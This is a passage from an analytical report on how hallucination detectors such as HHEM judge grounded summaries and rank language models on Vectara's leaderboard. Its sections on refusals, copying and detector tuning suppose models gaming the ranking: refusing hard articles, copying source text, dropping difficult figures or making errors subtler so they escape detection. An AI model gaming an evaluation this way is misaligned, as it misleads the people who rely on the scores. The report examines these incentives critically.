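Papers differ on whether a hedged guess counts as a hallucination. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) labels "I am not sure, but his name might be John" a hallucination because it proposes a specific name. Under the rules of *HalluScore*, a cautious answer is not a hallucination. Both papers deal with questions answered from memory, but anyone who labels grounded answers has to make the same choice, for example when the source doesn't give the man's first name.

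Under Mohammadi's rule, a hedge does not cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still counts as a claim about X. This seems the better rule for grounded output, since a reader may well act on a hedged guess. No published test seems to show whether HHEM follows this rule.

The opposite error, dropping a hedge that was in the source, is harder to catch. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the source stated that many job sites prohibit bots. The user asked whether they could run one, and the answer was "No". In another, the source stated that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, and the answer was that "the score needed is 6.5". The sources support almost every word in these answers, but the answers make stronger claims than the sources do.

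Once Mohammadi told the LLMs to answer only from the material, most of the remaining errors were added or strengthened claims, and the number found depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such a claim in 2% of the parts that the material covered when it judged its own answers, and in 8% when it judged those of Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers and found 17% and 19%, respectively.

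The human labels don't settle which judge was right. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreement (kappa) was 0.52 with Haiku and 0.61 with Sonnet. After rereading the disagreements, Mohammadi decided that Haiku had missed three strengthened answers, but that three of the human flags were wrong because they marked close paraphrases.

### Preambles

LLMs often open a summary with a line such as "Here's a concise summary of the passage". This line describes the response, not the events in the article, so on a strict reading the article doesn't support it.

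Another Hugging Face discussion, lema-balerion's *Unable to repro Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct results + Inconsistent behavior when running locally*, includes a real example. A summary by Llama 3.1 8B with this kind of opening scored 0.00031 in one run and 1.0 in the next. The score changed because the code loaded HHEM incorrectly, not because of the preamble. A summary without a preamble also swung between 0 and 1.

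With the correct code, HHEM-2.1-Open flagged only 3.0% of the Llama summaries. If many of those summaries open with a preamble, preambles can't cause many false alarms on whole summaries. They could be more of a problem when a summary is split into claims, because the preamble may become a claim of its own. Developers can avoid this by deleting preambles before scoring.

### Heavy paraphrase

A detector should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. Some rewrites used synonyms or simpler sentences. Others replaced a statement with an equivalent negation, such as changing "the court upheld the ruling" to "the court did not overturn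 the ruling".

None of the six detectors was completely stable. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on the legal summaries after paraphrasing, shortening or negation. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's scores changed very little overall, but it had trouble with the negations, especially in legal text. Mujahid and colleagues didn't test HHEM. They used an NLI model rather than people to check that the rewrites kept their meaning, so some of the drops may be correct responses to errors GPT-4o introduced.

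LLM judges also have trouble with looser rewording. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs explain in one sentence what a speaker in an interview was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's faithfulness ratings of these sentences often differed from human ratings, particularly when the interpretation was not literal. Some disagreement was likely because the people rated accuracy and nuance, not only whether the interview supported the interpretation.

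### Sound inferences

One FaithBench source reports that 23% of a university's students belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. The response describes the university as having "a diverse student body". Bao and colleagues label this a benign hallucination because the source doesn't assess diversity, though they call the inference reasonable. Other careful readers might call it supported. RAGAS's rejection of simple sums is harder to defend, because the result follows from the source with certainty.

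Detectors can also reject a sound inference because they are given too little of the source at once. Mujahid and colleagues compared each sentence of the original legal summaries with the most similar sentences in the judgment. The summaries averaged 0.36 on AlignScore when it was given only those source sentences, and 0.64 when it was also given the two sentences on either side. The summaries were the same both times, so many of the low scores probably came from missing evidence. Broad statements that condense a large part of a judgment also scored lower than specific ones.

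### True background from memory

Detectors treat benign hallucinations, such as the addition of Joe Biden's first name, inconsistently. These are o3-mini's verdicts on FaithBench when Tamber and colleagues showed it the human labels for other summaries of the same passage:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
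| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

Even with those labels, the judge split the 84 benign summaries 50 to 34. When it had "benign" as a third option, it chose that for only 10 of them.

HHEM-2.1-Open passes most benign summaries. Under the worst-label rule, FaithBench has about 175 consistent and 74 benign summaries. HHEM's scores imply that it flagged only about 12 of these 249, so at least 62 of the benign ones must have passed. But it also passed about 91% of the summaries with worse labels, so this doesn't show that it can distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones.

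The Zanzibar study shows how much the treatment of true additions can change a hallucination rate. To estimate how many hallucinations Lynx had missed, Ren had GPT-5 check, for each model and prompt, 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed. With the third prompt, Qwen's hallucination rate was 0.97% when Ren counted only the genuine flags and 96.0% after the correction for missed cases, which implies that GPT-5 rejected about 48 of the 50 answers.

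The higher figure, 96.0%, may be closer to the truth if any unsupported addition counts as a hallucination, as it does under HHEM's definition. Ren's own definition also includes clinical claims that go beyond the passages. By that standard, Lynx missed nearly all of the hallucinated answers. Ren dismisses the figure as a measure of length, because Qwen wrote long answers and GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it wasn't in the three passages supplied. The lower figure is more useful if the assistant is allowed to add correct advice, but someone would then need to check that the advice is correct, and no clinician has done so.

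### One wrong detail in a long response

Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, a page of its product documentation, says that a low score means the summary probably contains one or more inaccuracies, "however minor". A single wrong date should therefore be enough to give a long summary a low score. HHEM-1.0's score of 0.98 for the *Boyhood* summary and HHEM-2.1-Open's recall of 32% on RAGTruth show that such an error often doesn't lower the score enough.

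The obvious remedy is to check shorter pieces. When Bao and colleagues ran detectors on single sentences from FaithBench, most did somewhat better than on whole summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy rose from 52.0% to 54.4%. False alarms made up a larger share of the detectors' errors on single sentences, and they are also the main drawback of claim splitting.

### What claim splitting gains and loses

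Claim splitting goes further than checking sentences, because one sentence may contain several claims. These are the balanced accuracies that Tamber and colleagues measured for three detectors on whole summaries and on split claims:

| Test set | HHEM-2.1-Open, whole | HHEM-2.1-Open, split | AlignScore (large), whole | AlignScore (large), split | MiniCheck (7B), whole | MiniCheck (7B), split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
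| FaithBench | 52.6% | 66.7% | 50.3% | 62.8% | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 64.4% | 67.7% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 73.3% |
| AggreFact-SOTA | 76.6% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.9% | 79.9% | 74.3% |
| TofuEval meetings | 69.4% | 60.9% | 57.4% | 56.1% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Average | 65.8% | 67.1% | 58.3% | 65.2% | 73.5% | 71.2% |

Splitting summaries before checking them raises HHEM's score by 14 points on FaithBench and 3 on RAGTruth, but lowers it by 3 on AggreFact-SOTA and more than 8 on TofuEval. The FaithBench gain may be a little inflated, because HHEM was used to help select the passages. Most of the gain is probably real, since AlignScore was not used in the selection and still gained over 12 points. Splitting helps most where a detector's results were close to chance. MiniCheck already did well on whole summaries from the other three datasets, and splitting made it less accurate on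 all three.

The small changes in balanced accuracy conceal a large change in behaviour. Combining HHEM's balanced accuracy with its macro F1 and the number of summaries in each class gives these approximate rates:

| Test set | Recall, whole | Recall, split | Specificity, whole | Specificity, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithBench | 8% | 60% | 98% | 73% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 32% | 86% | 97% | 49% |
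| AggreFact-SOTA | 68% | 76% | 85% | 70% |

On RAGTruth, splitting lets HHEM catch about 176 of the 204 hallucinated summaries instead of 65. But HHEM then also flags about 350 of the 696 supported summaries instead of 21, so automatically blocking flagged summaries would remove about half of the supported ones.

These false alarms add up because a response usually fails if any one of its claims fails. If a detector wrongly flags each supported claim with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a faultless response of n claims is:

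1 − (1 − f)^n

If f, the rate at which a detector wrongly flags single claims, is 2%, it will flag 9.6% of faultless responses with 5 claims and 33% of those with 20. To keep false alarms at 5% for responses of 20 claims, f would have to be below 0.26%. If every split summary in RAGTruth had ten claims, an f of about 7% would produce HHEM's false-alarm rate of 51% on them, so that rate doesn't necessarily mean that HHEM judges single claims very badly.

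A detector's mistakes are not fully independent. If it misjudges one claim because of an unusual name, it may misjudge every other claim that contains the name. The mistakes then fall on fewer responses, so the formula overstates how many faultless responses the detector flags.

False alarms can also make recall look better than it is. Suppose one of a response's 20 claims is false, and the detector catches false claims 60% of the time and wrongly flags supported ones 2% of the time. Out of 100 such responses, it will flag about 73, but in 13 of those it will have flagged only supported claims and missed the false one. Those 13 responses count as correctly flagged, but a user who checks the flagged claims will find nothing wrong with them.

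In FaithBench, RAGAS with GPT-4o had the best balanced accuracy on whole summaries, at 62.3%, but only 50.0% when Bao and colleagues used its verdicts on claims to judge single sentences. They suggest that RAGAS overlooks some statements, which may explain the difference. They also counted any sentence it didn't check as consistent, which would lower its recall.

Splitting a response into claims can also remove context. Suppose a summary of a council meeting reads, "Members rejected the new car park. It would have cost $2 million." A careless split turns the second sentence into "The car park cost $2 million", which is false because nobody built it. A pronoun without its name, or a figure without its year, can also make a supported claim look unsupported. This may partly explain why HHEM does worse with split claims on TofuEval's meetings, where several people discuss several proposals.

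Splitting can also hide errors. GPT-4o's summary of the "Hourglass" passage put Disclosure's song on James Taylor's album of the same name. If the splitter produces "Hourglass is a song by Disclosure" and "Hourglass is an album by James Taylor", the passage supports both claims, and the detector never receives the false claim that the song is on the album.

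## What happens when HHEM is used to rank language models?

Vectara's leaderboard has each LLM summarise the same set of articles and ranks the LLMs by their hallucination rate, the share of summaries that HHEM flags. The ranking can still be reliable when HHEM makes many errors, provided they affect every LLM equally, but it becomes unreliable if HHEM misses more of one LLM's hallucinations than another's.

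### The first leaderboard

The first version of Vectara's leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Tamber and colleagues give a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer, which leaves little to summarise. Vectara excluded 169 documents that at least one LLM refused to summarise and calculated hallucination rates from the other 831. In the November 2023 table, which survives in a copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates of 12 LLMs, at 3.0%, and Google's PaLM-Chat had the highest, at 27.2%.

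By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 LLMs, and the best ones had almost the same hallucination rates. In an August 2025 copy of the table in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, the top five range from 0.6% to 0.9%. That is a difference of about three summaries, so their order could easily be due to chance. Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for building a new leaderboard.

Some of the rankings are odd. Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4, with a hallucination rate of 3.7% compared with 4.8%. But Qwen's summaries averaged 65 words and Claude's averaged 110, and longer summaries have more room for errors. HHEM flagged about one summary for every 1,800 words from Qwen and one for every 2,300 from Claude, so by that crude measure Claude was more faithful.

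Vectara's documents are inconsistent about which detector produced these rates. The copied table lists the commercial HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues name HHEM-2.1-Open. The commercial model seems more likely, because the Hugging Face user who tried to reproduce the result for Llama 3.1 8B eventually got 3.0% with the open model, compared with 5.4% in the table.

### The leaderboard of late 2025

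Vectara replaced the articles, the prompt and the detector in late 2025. The new set has 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and the longest run to 32,000 tokens. Vectara classes about half as high complexity, including a passage from a chip manual about which pins control how a device starts up. The new detector is the commercial HHEM-2.3. Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers can't tune their LLMs to them, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a guide to the project by the software agency DEV.co.

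Under the new prompt, the LLM must use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. The ban on inference is stricter than HHEM's own standard. If the passage is unreadable or has too little content, the LLM should reply with a set sentence saying that it can't summarise the passage.

These refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate. On the first leaderboard, Vectara compared all the LLMs on documents that every one of them had summarised. On the new one, each LLM's rate covers only the articles it summarised, so an LLM can improve its rate by refusing difficult articles. For example, an LLM that would hallucinate on 10 of every 100 articles can lower its rate from 10% to 5.3% (5 in 95) by refusing 5 of those 10. Vectara publishes an answer rate for this reason, and its chart of the top 25 at launch left out LLMs that answered less than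 95% of the time, though the LLM in this example would still meet that threshold.

Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and inexpensive Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini-3-pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and was not in the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and Vectara was still updating the project in May 2026.

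The ranking differed from the one a few months earlier. In the August table, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite was 44th with a hallucination rate of 2.9%, behind gpt-oss-120b (2.4%) and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (1.4%). Long articles may have exposed weaknesses that short ones didn't. But Vectara changed the prompt and the detector at the same time, and didn't publish a comparison that isolates any of these changes.

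With 7,731 articles, chance matters much less than before. The 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 0.8 for Gemini-3-pro. However, adding articles does not reduce the rate at which HHEM itself makes mistakes.

Those mistakes also make it harder to interpret Vectara's finding that hallucination rates tend to rise with article length. LLMs may well make more errors on long articles, but they can also write longer summaries of them under the 20% rule, and HHEM's accuracy varies with the source's length.

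### How detector errors change a rate

The observed hallucination rate has two parts, the hallucinated summaries that the detector catches and the supported ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

HHEM-2.1-Open had a recall of 0.319 and a specificity of 0.970 on RAGTruth's summaries. These figures illustrate the formula, though they don't apply to HHEM-2.3, whose recall was much higher in Vectara's own tests. If an LLM hallucinates in 100 of 1,000 summaries, the detector catches about 32 of them and wrongly flags 27 of the other 900. The observed rate is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%, instead of the true 10%.

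| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 14.6% |

The detector overstates the hallucination rate of LLMs whose true rate is below 4.2% and understates it for those above. Each extra percentage point in the true rate adds only 0.289 (recall plus specificity, minus 1) points to the observed rate. An LLM with a true rate of 20% therefore appears to hallucinate only one and a half times as often as one with a true rate of 10%. The ranking stays the same as long as recall and specificity are the same for every LLM.

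Vectara's change of detector in 2024 shows the effect on real rates. The first leaderboard started with HHEM-1.0 and Vectara later switched it to HHEM-2.1. For six LLMs, the average summary length and the answer rate are identical in the 2023 and 2025 tables, so both detectors almost certainly scored the same summaries:

| LLM | Average length | Rate with HHEM-1.0 | Rate with HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
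| GPT-4 | 81.1 words | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 words | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 words | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 words | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.1 words | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 87.5 words | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Claude 2's hallucination rate was less than three times GPT-4's under the old detector and nearly ten times under the new one. A detector with better recall and fewer false alarms would produce this pattern, lowering the rates of the best LLMs and raising those of the worst. The two smaller Llama models also swapped places, but this may be chance, since they were only two or three summaries apart in 2023. The 8.5% rate reported for Claude 2 depended as much on HHEM-1.0 as on Claude.

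### How the order can flip

Recall is unlikely to be the same for every LLM. One LLM might contradict the source outright, while another adds a plausible detail to a long and otherwise faithful summary, which HHEM often misses. Suppose specificity is 0.970 for both, but recall differs:

| | True rate | Recall | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A | 20% | 0.2 | 6.4% |
| LLM B | 15% | 0.4 | 8.6% |

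LLM A hallucinates more often but ranks higher because its hallucinations are harder to detect. These recall figures are invented, and a better detector leaves less room for such differences. Still, the example suggests an awkward incentive, because a developer can improve an LLM's position by making its hallucinations either rarer or subtler, and the leaderboard doesn't show which happened.

Differences in specificity can have the same effect. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of one LLM's supported summaries and 6% of another's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more freely, the second will look about 4 points worse even if both are equally faithful. On the first leaderboard, 4 points separated the top model from about 80th place.

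### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Corrected with the RAGTruth figures, an observed rate of 5.9% becomes (0.059 − 0.030) / 0.289, or 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula breaks down if recall and specificity were measured on different text from the summaries being ranked. The August 2025 leader, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, had an observed rate of 0.6%, for which the formula gives an impossible true rate of −8%. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of supported summaries could produce a rate as low as 0.6% only by luck. HHEM-2.1's false-alarm rate on this LLM's summaries must have been well under 1%, so its specificity there was clearly higher than the open model's on RAGTruth.

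The correction also magnifies every other error. Dividing by 0.289 multiplies the margin of error by about 3.5. With 831 articles, an observed rate of 5.9% has a margin of about 1.6 points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 16%. A mistaken recall figure would also change the corrected rate. An observed 8.8% corresponds to a true rate of 20% if recall is 0.319, but only 15.6% if it is 0.4.

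A fair correction would need separate recall and specificity figures for each LLM, so people would have to label some of each LLM's summaries. For one LLM, a simpler method that doesn't need recall or specificity is to label a random sample of the summaries HHEM flagged and another of those it passed. The average of the two samples' hallucination rates, weighted by the number of summaries in each group, is an estimate of the LLM's true rate. Vectara doesn't seem to have published such labels for the new leaderboard.

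In the launch results, HHEM-2.3 flagged 3.3% of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of the supported ones. If the false-alarm rate was no higher for Gemini-3-pro, at least about 10 percentage points of its 13.6% rate came from summaries with real unsupported content. However, Gemini-3-pro's style could trigger more false alarms.

### The ranking against human labels

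Tamber and colleagues compared the first leaderboard's ranking of the ten LLMs in FaithBench with a human ranking, based on how many of each LLM's summaries annotators had marked as unwanted, benign or questionable. HHEM's leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of LLMs in the opposite order to the annotators. FaithJudge, the team's LLM judge, which is given human labels for other summaries of the same passage, reversed six pairs.

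A random order would get 22 or 23 pairs wrong on average, and about one random order in seven would do at least as well as HHEM. So on this test alone, we can't be confident that HHEM's ranking of these ten LLMs was better than a random one. Only about one random order in a thousand would match FaithJudge.

The comparison favours FaithJudge over HHEM. FaithBench covers only passages on which detectors disagreed, while the leaderboard's rates come from the whole set of articles. Some of the 16 inversions may therefore reflect real differences between how LLMs handle difficult passages and ordinary ones. FaithJudge used the same passages as the annotators and had access to their notes. With 75 summaries per LLM, chance also affects the human ranking considerably, and the ranking changes depending on which of the three labels are counted.

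HHEM is less likely to rank two LLMs in the wrong order when their hallucination rates are far apart. For example, GPT-4o (1.5% in August 2025) is probably more faithful than TII's Falcon 7B (29.9%). But most people choosing an LLM are comparing models with much closer rates.

### DeepSeek-R1 and true additions

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have often had high hallucination rates on the leaderboard. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports a rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3, an earlier model that doesn't reason this way.

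Vectara also had pairs of LLM judges, drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, score the same summaries. The judges also gave R1 a higher hallucination rate than V3, but the gap was much smaller than under HHEM. Depending on the pair, R1's rate was 3.1% to 4.4% and V3's was 2.0% to 3.0%. HHEM gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a higher rate than GPT-4o (2.4% and 1.5%), while all three pairs of judges gave it a lower one. The difference between those two models is about nine summaries in a thousand under HHEM and five under the judges, so neither ordering is reliable.

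Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* offers an explanation. Given a two-line article about *Weekly Idol*, a show hosted by a comedian and a rapper, R1 described it as a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the article. It also added "COVID-19" to a passage that gave case numbers without naming the disease. R1 inferred cannabis from the police report about the grow house, as PaLM had.

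To see how common such additions were, Vectara picked 50 articles at random from those where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then labelled both summaries:

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Almost all of the difference between R1 and V3 on these articles comes from benign hallucinations. This fits the LLM judges' results, because the judges passed most of the benign additions. As a rough check, if 13 in 46 of R1's flagged summaries had a hallucination that wasn't benign, R1's rate of such summaries would be 4.0%. The same calculation for V3, with 12 in 19, gives 2.5%. Both rates are within the ranges that the LLM judges gave.

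So R1 does add more unsupported material, and by HHEM's definition it deserves its low ranking. A law firm that wants nothing in a summary beyond the document should take the 14.3% figure seriously, but the figure would mislead a reader who doesn't mind additions such as the fact that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean.

The sample also suggests that V3's rate of 3.9% is too low. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. With the counts in the table, this implies that HHEM had passed 40 to 46 of the 50 V3 summaries, and that about 30% of those it passed were hallucinated. The articles aren't typical, since HHEM had flagged at least one summary of each, so V3's overall rate may be far below 30%. But if even 3% of the ordinary summaries that HHEM passed were hallucinated, V3's rate would rise from 3.9% to nearly 7%.

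Vectara concludes that HHEM is better than an LLM judge at finding benign hallucinations, because a judge with a simple prompt agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries. A judge told to work sentence by sentence agreed on 78%. The sample favours HHEM, since most of R1's summaries were included because HHEM had flagged them. A program that flagged all 50 would have agreed with the annotators on 92%, slightly more than HHEM did.

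### Whether reasoning is to blame

Vectara tested whether reasoning itself causes the additions. It gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for each article and asked for a concise summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. R1's reasoning text therefore doesn't seem to cause the additions, and Vectara suspects the cause is how DeepSeek trained R1.

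The August 2025 table, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, has more pairs of similar models that differ in how much they reason:

| Models compared | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 (later versions) | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental versions | 1.3% | 1.8% |
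| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini, low and high settings | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal and high settings | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Reasoning has no consistent effect on how often HHEM flags a model's summaries. The gap between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 disappeared in their next versions, because R1 improved and V3 got worse. QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words against 68 for Qwen2.5-32B, so length may explain some of QwQ's high rate. The leaderboard lists GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, and the higher setting had far fewer flags.

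Reasoning models also do better in an independent test than in Vectara's table. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* concludes that reasoning models are better overall at avoiding hallucinations. That conclusion covers both factual errors and unfaithfulness, but HKU also published separate faithfulness scores out of 100. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 100 and GPT-4o scored 80, whereas Vectara's table ranks them in the opposite order, with hallucination rates of 6.8% for o3 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. But turning on reasoning lowered Claude 4 Opus's faithfulness score from 96 to 92 and Doubao 1.5 Pro's from 88 to 84.

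All of HKU's faithfulness scores are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 test items, so a 4-point drop could come from a single item. HKU's idea of faithfulness also seems to include following the user's instructions, which HHEM doesn't measure. The results for o3 and GPT-4o still conflict enough to show that which model is "more faithful" can depend on the test.

On the new leaderboard, Vectara again found high hallucination rates for reasoning models, but it didn't report how many of the flagged summaries contained only benign additions. Gemini-3-pro's 13.6% could be mostly remarks like the one about *Weekly Idol* or mostly wrong figures from financial reports, a difference that would matter to a buyer. Either kind would break the new prompt's rules, so the rate also partly measures how well an LLM follows instructions.

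### Copying

An LLM that copied the article instead of summarising it would do very well on the leaderboard, since HHEM passes exact copies. Vectara has acknowledged this since the first version. It replies in the project's FAQ that summary quality is a separate question, that a model that only copied would fail at everything else, and that nobody should use the hallucination rate on its own. Tamber and colleagues also list copying as a limitation of their work.

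An LLM that obeys the new 20% limit can't copy a whole article, but it can still copy the first fifth. News articles usually begin with the main points, so the copied text might be a passable summary. The first fifth of a contract or a technical manual could be definitions and a table of contents, and HHEM would still pass it because every sentence is in the source.

No major developer is likely to release an LLM that only copies, but the ranking also rewards less extreme versions of the same behaviour. HHEM is less likely to flag an LLM that keeps close to the article's wording than one that combines three paragraphs into a new sentence, even if the new sentence is accurate and more useful. An LLM can also avoid getting difficult figures wrong by leaving them out. Vectara publishes the average length of each LLM's summaries, which would reveal some of this behaviour, but doesn't measure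 whether the summaries include the important points.

Developers could also train an LLM to score well on HHEM by rewarding summaries that the open version rates highly. Vectara said in its FAQ that none of the ranked models had been trained on HHEM's output, but that this might happen in future, and promised to keep changing the detector and the documents. The private articles and closed detector used in 2025 make this kind of training harder, but they also prevent outsiders from rescoring the summaries.

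### Vectara's commercial interest

Vectara runs the leaderboard, owns the detector and sells products based on it. The launch post for the new leaderboard ends by offering customers HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and high hallucination rates for well-known LLMs help to sell both. Vectara also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, on the first leaderboard, where it came fifth in August 2025 with a rate of 0.9%. There is no evidence that Vectara favoured it, but a company that can test its LLM against the detector as often as it likes has an advantage over other developers.

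Vectara has also published some of the strongest evidence against HHEM. Its researchers helped write the FaithBench paper, in which HHEM-2.1-Open did little better than chance, and the paper that reported the 16 inversions. The second paper proposes FaithJudge as a better judge and introduces a separate leaderboard based on it. Vectara still chose HHEM for the larger leaderboard it launched in the same year. One reason may be the cost of the human labels that FaithJudge would need for all 7,731 articles.

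## Should a small classifier judge a broad benchmark of grounded factuality?

A broad benchmark would compare LLMs on several kinds of grounded output, including summaries, answers and descriptions of data, with sources from many fields. A small classifier costs little to run as the judge, anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open one, and it can't favour its own output because it doesn't generate text. However, its accuracy varies from task to task, HHEM misses many hallucinations and doesn't explain its scores, and developers could tune their LLMs to score well on it. LLM judges share some of these weaknesses.

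### Cost and speed

In Vectara's 2024 timings, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds and RAGAS with GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds. RAGAS checks responses claim by claim, so the gap would be smaller for a judge that reads each response once.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, give current figures. They tested five decision models, which choose between verdicts that the user defines and output a probability for each, without writing any text. Jev is one of these. For comparison, they ran GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI LLM, on the same 2,675 RAGTruth responses:

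| Judge | Cost per 1,000 responses | Average time per response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | $0.03 | 0.34 seconds |
| Jev | $0.08 | 0.28 seconds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.10 | 2.0 seconds |

A service that checks a million answers a day would pay about $4,100 a day for GPT-6 Sol and $34 for Perplexity Decider. A benchmark needs far fewer checks. At GPT-6 Sol's price, judging one LLM's summaries of all 7,731 articles on Vectara's leaderboard would cost about $32, or perhaps a few times that, because many of the articles are long. Cost is therefore a good reason to use a small detector in a product, but a weak reason to use one in a benchmark.

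Claim splitting can change this by multiplying the number of checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. If each check cost as much as one of GPT-6 Sol's verdicts on RAGTruth, checking one biography would cost 53 to 84 cents.

### Repeatable scores

Anyone can keep a copy of HHEM-2.1-Open and rescore the same responses years later, but a company that offers an LLM over the internet can change it at any time. This may be why GPT-4's precision and recall on RAGTruth nearly swapped values between two tests, as did GPT-3.5's, even though Vectara reports using the same prompt template as the earlier test. If a leaderboard's judge changes like this, LLMs tested after the update are held to a different standard from those tested before it.

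But LLM judges can have fixed weights too. In the 2025 comparison by Tamber and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download, was almost as accurate as GPT-4o. It needs much more expensive hardware than HHEM, but a benchmark builder could rent the hardware for a few hours. Vectara's own leaderboard doesn't have the advantage of open weights, because it uses a closed version of HHEM and Vectara has changed the detector at least twice.

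### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Tamber and colleagues averaged balanced accuracy over four sets of summaries (AggreFact-SOTA, RAGTruth, TofuEval's meetings and FaithBench). These are the results when each detector read whole summaries, with the best prompt for each LLM:

| Detector | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 8 billion | 58.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.1 billion | 65.8% |
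| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (the largest MiniCheck) | 7 billion | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 72 billion | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Undisclosed | 77.4% |

HHEM did well for its size, beating an LLM about 70 times as large. But the LLMs it was compared with are now old, and the four test sets contain only summaries.

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, compared HHEM-2.1-Open with nine newer and older LLM judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters on question answering. They used RAGTruth's answers, TRIVIA+ and HaluBench, which combines answers from six datasets. These are some of the AUCs:

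| Detector | RAGTruth answers | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.726 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.751 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.688 | 0.754 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B with a trained classifier | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 |

If HHEM were added to the nine judges, it would rank third of ten on RAGTruth's answers and ninth of ten on HaluBench. Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's training set, so one would expect this pattern if the detector learned that dataset well and transfers unevenly to others. A benchmark builder who validated HHEM only on RAGTruth would choose it over seven judges, most of which do better on HaluBench.

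One possible response is to train a small classifier for the benchmark's own tasks, as in the last row of the table. Volodichev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B read the source and answer, then trained a very simple classifier on its internal numbers, using labelled examples from the same dataset. This classifier beat every judge on HaluBench and TRIVIA+. Even a version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.814 on HaluBench and 0.796 on TRIVIA+.

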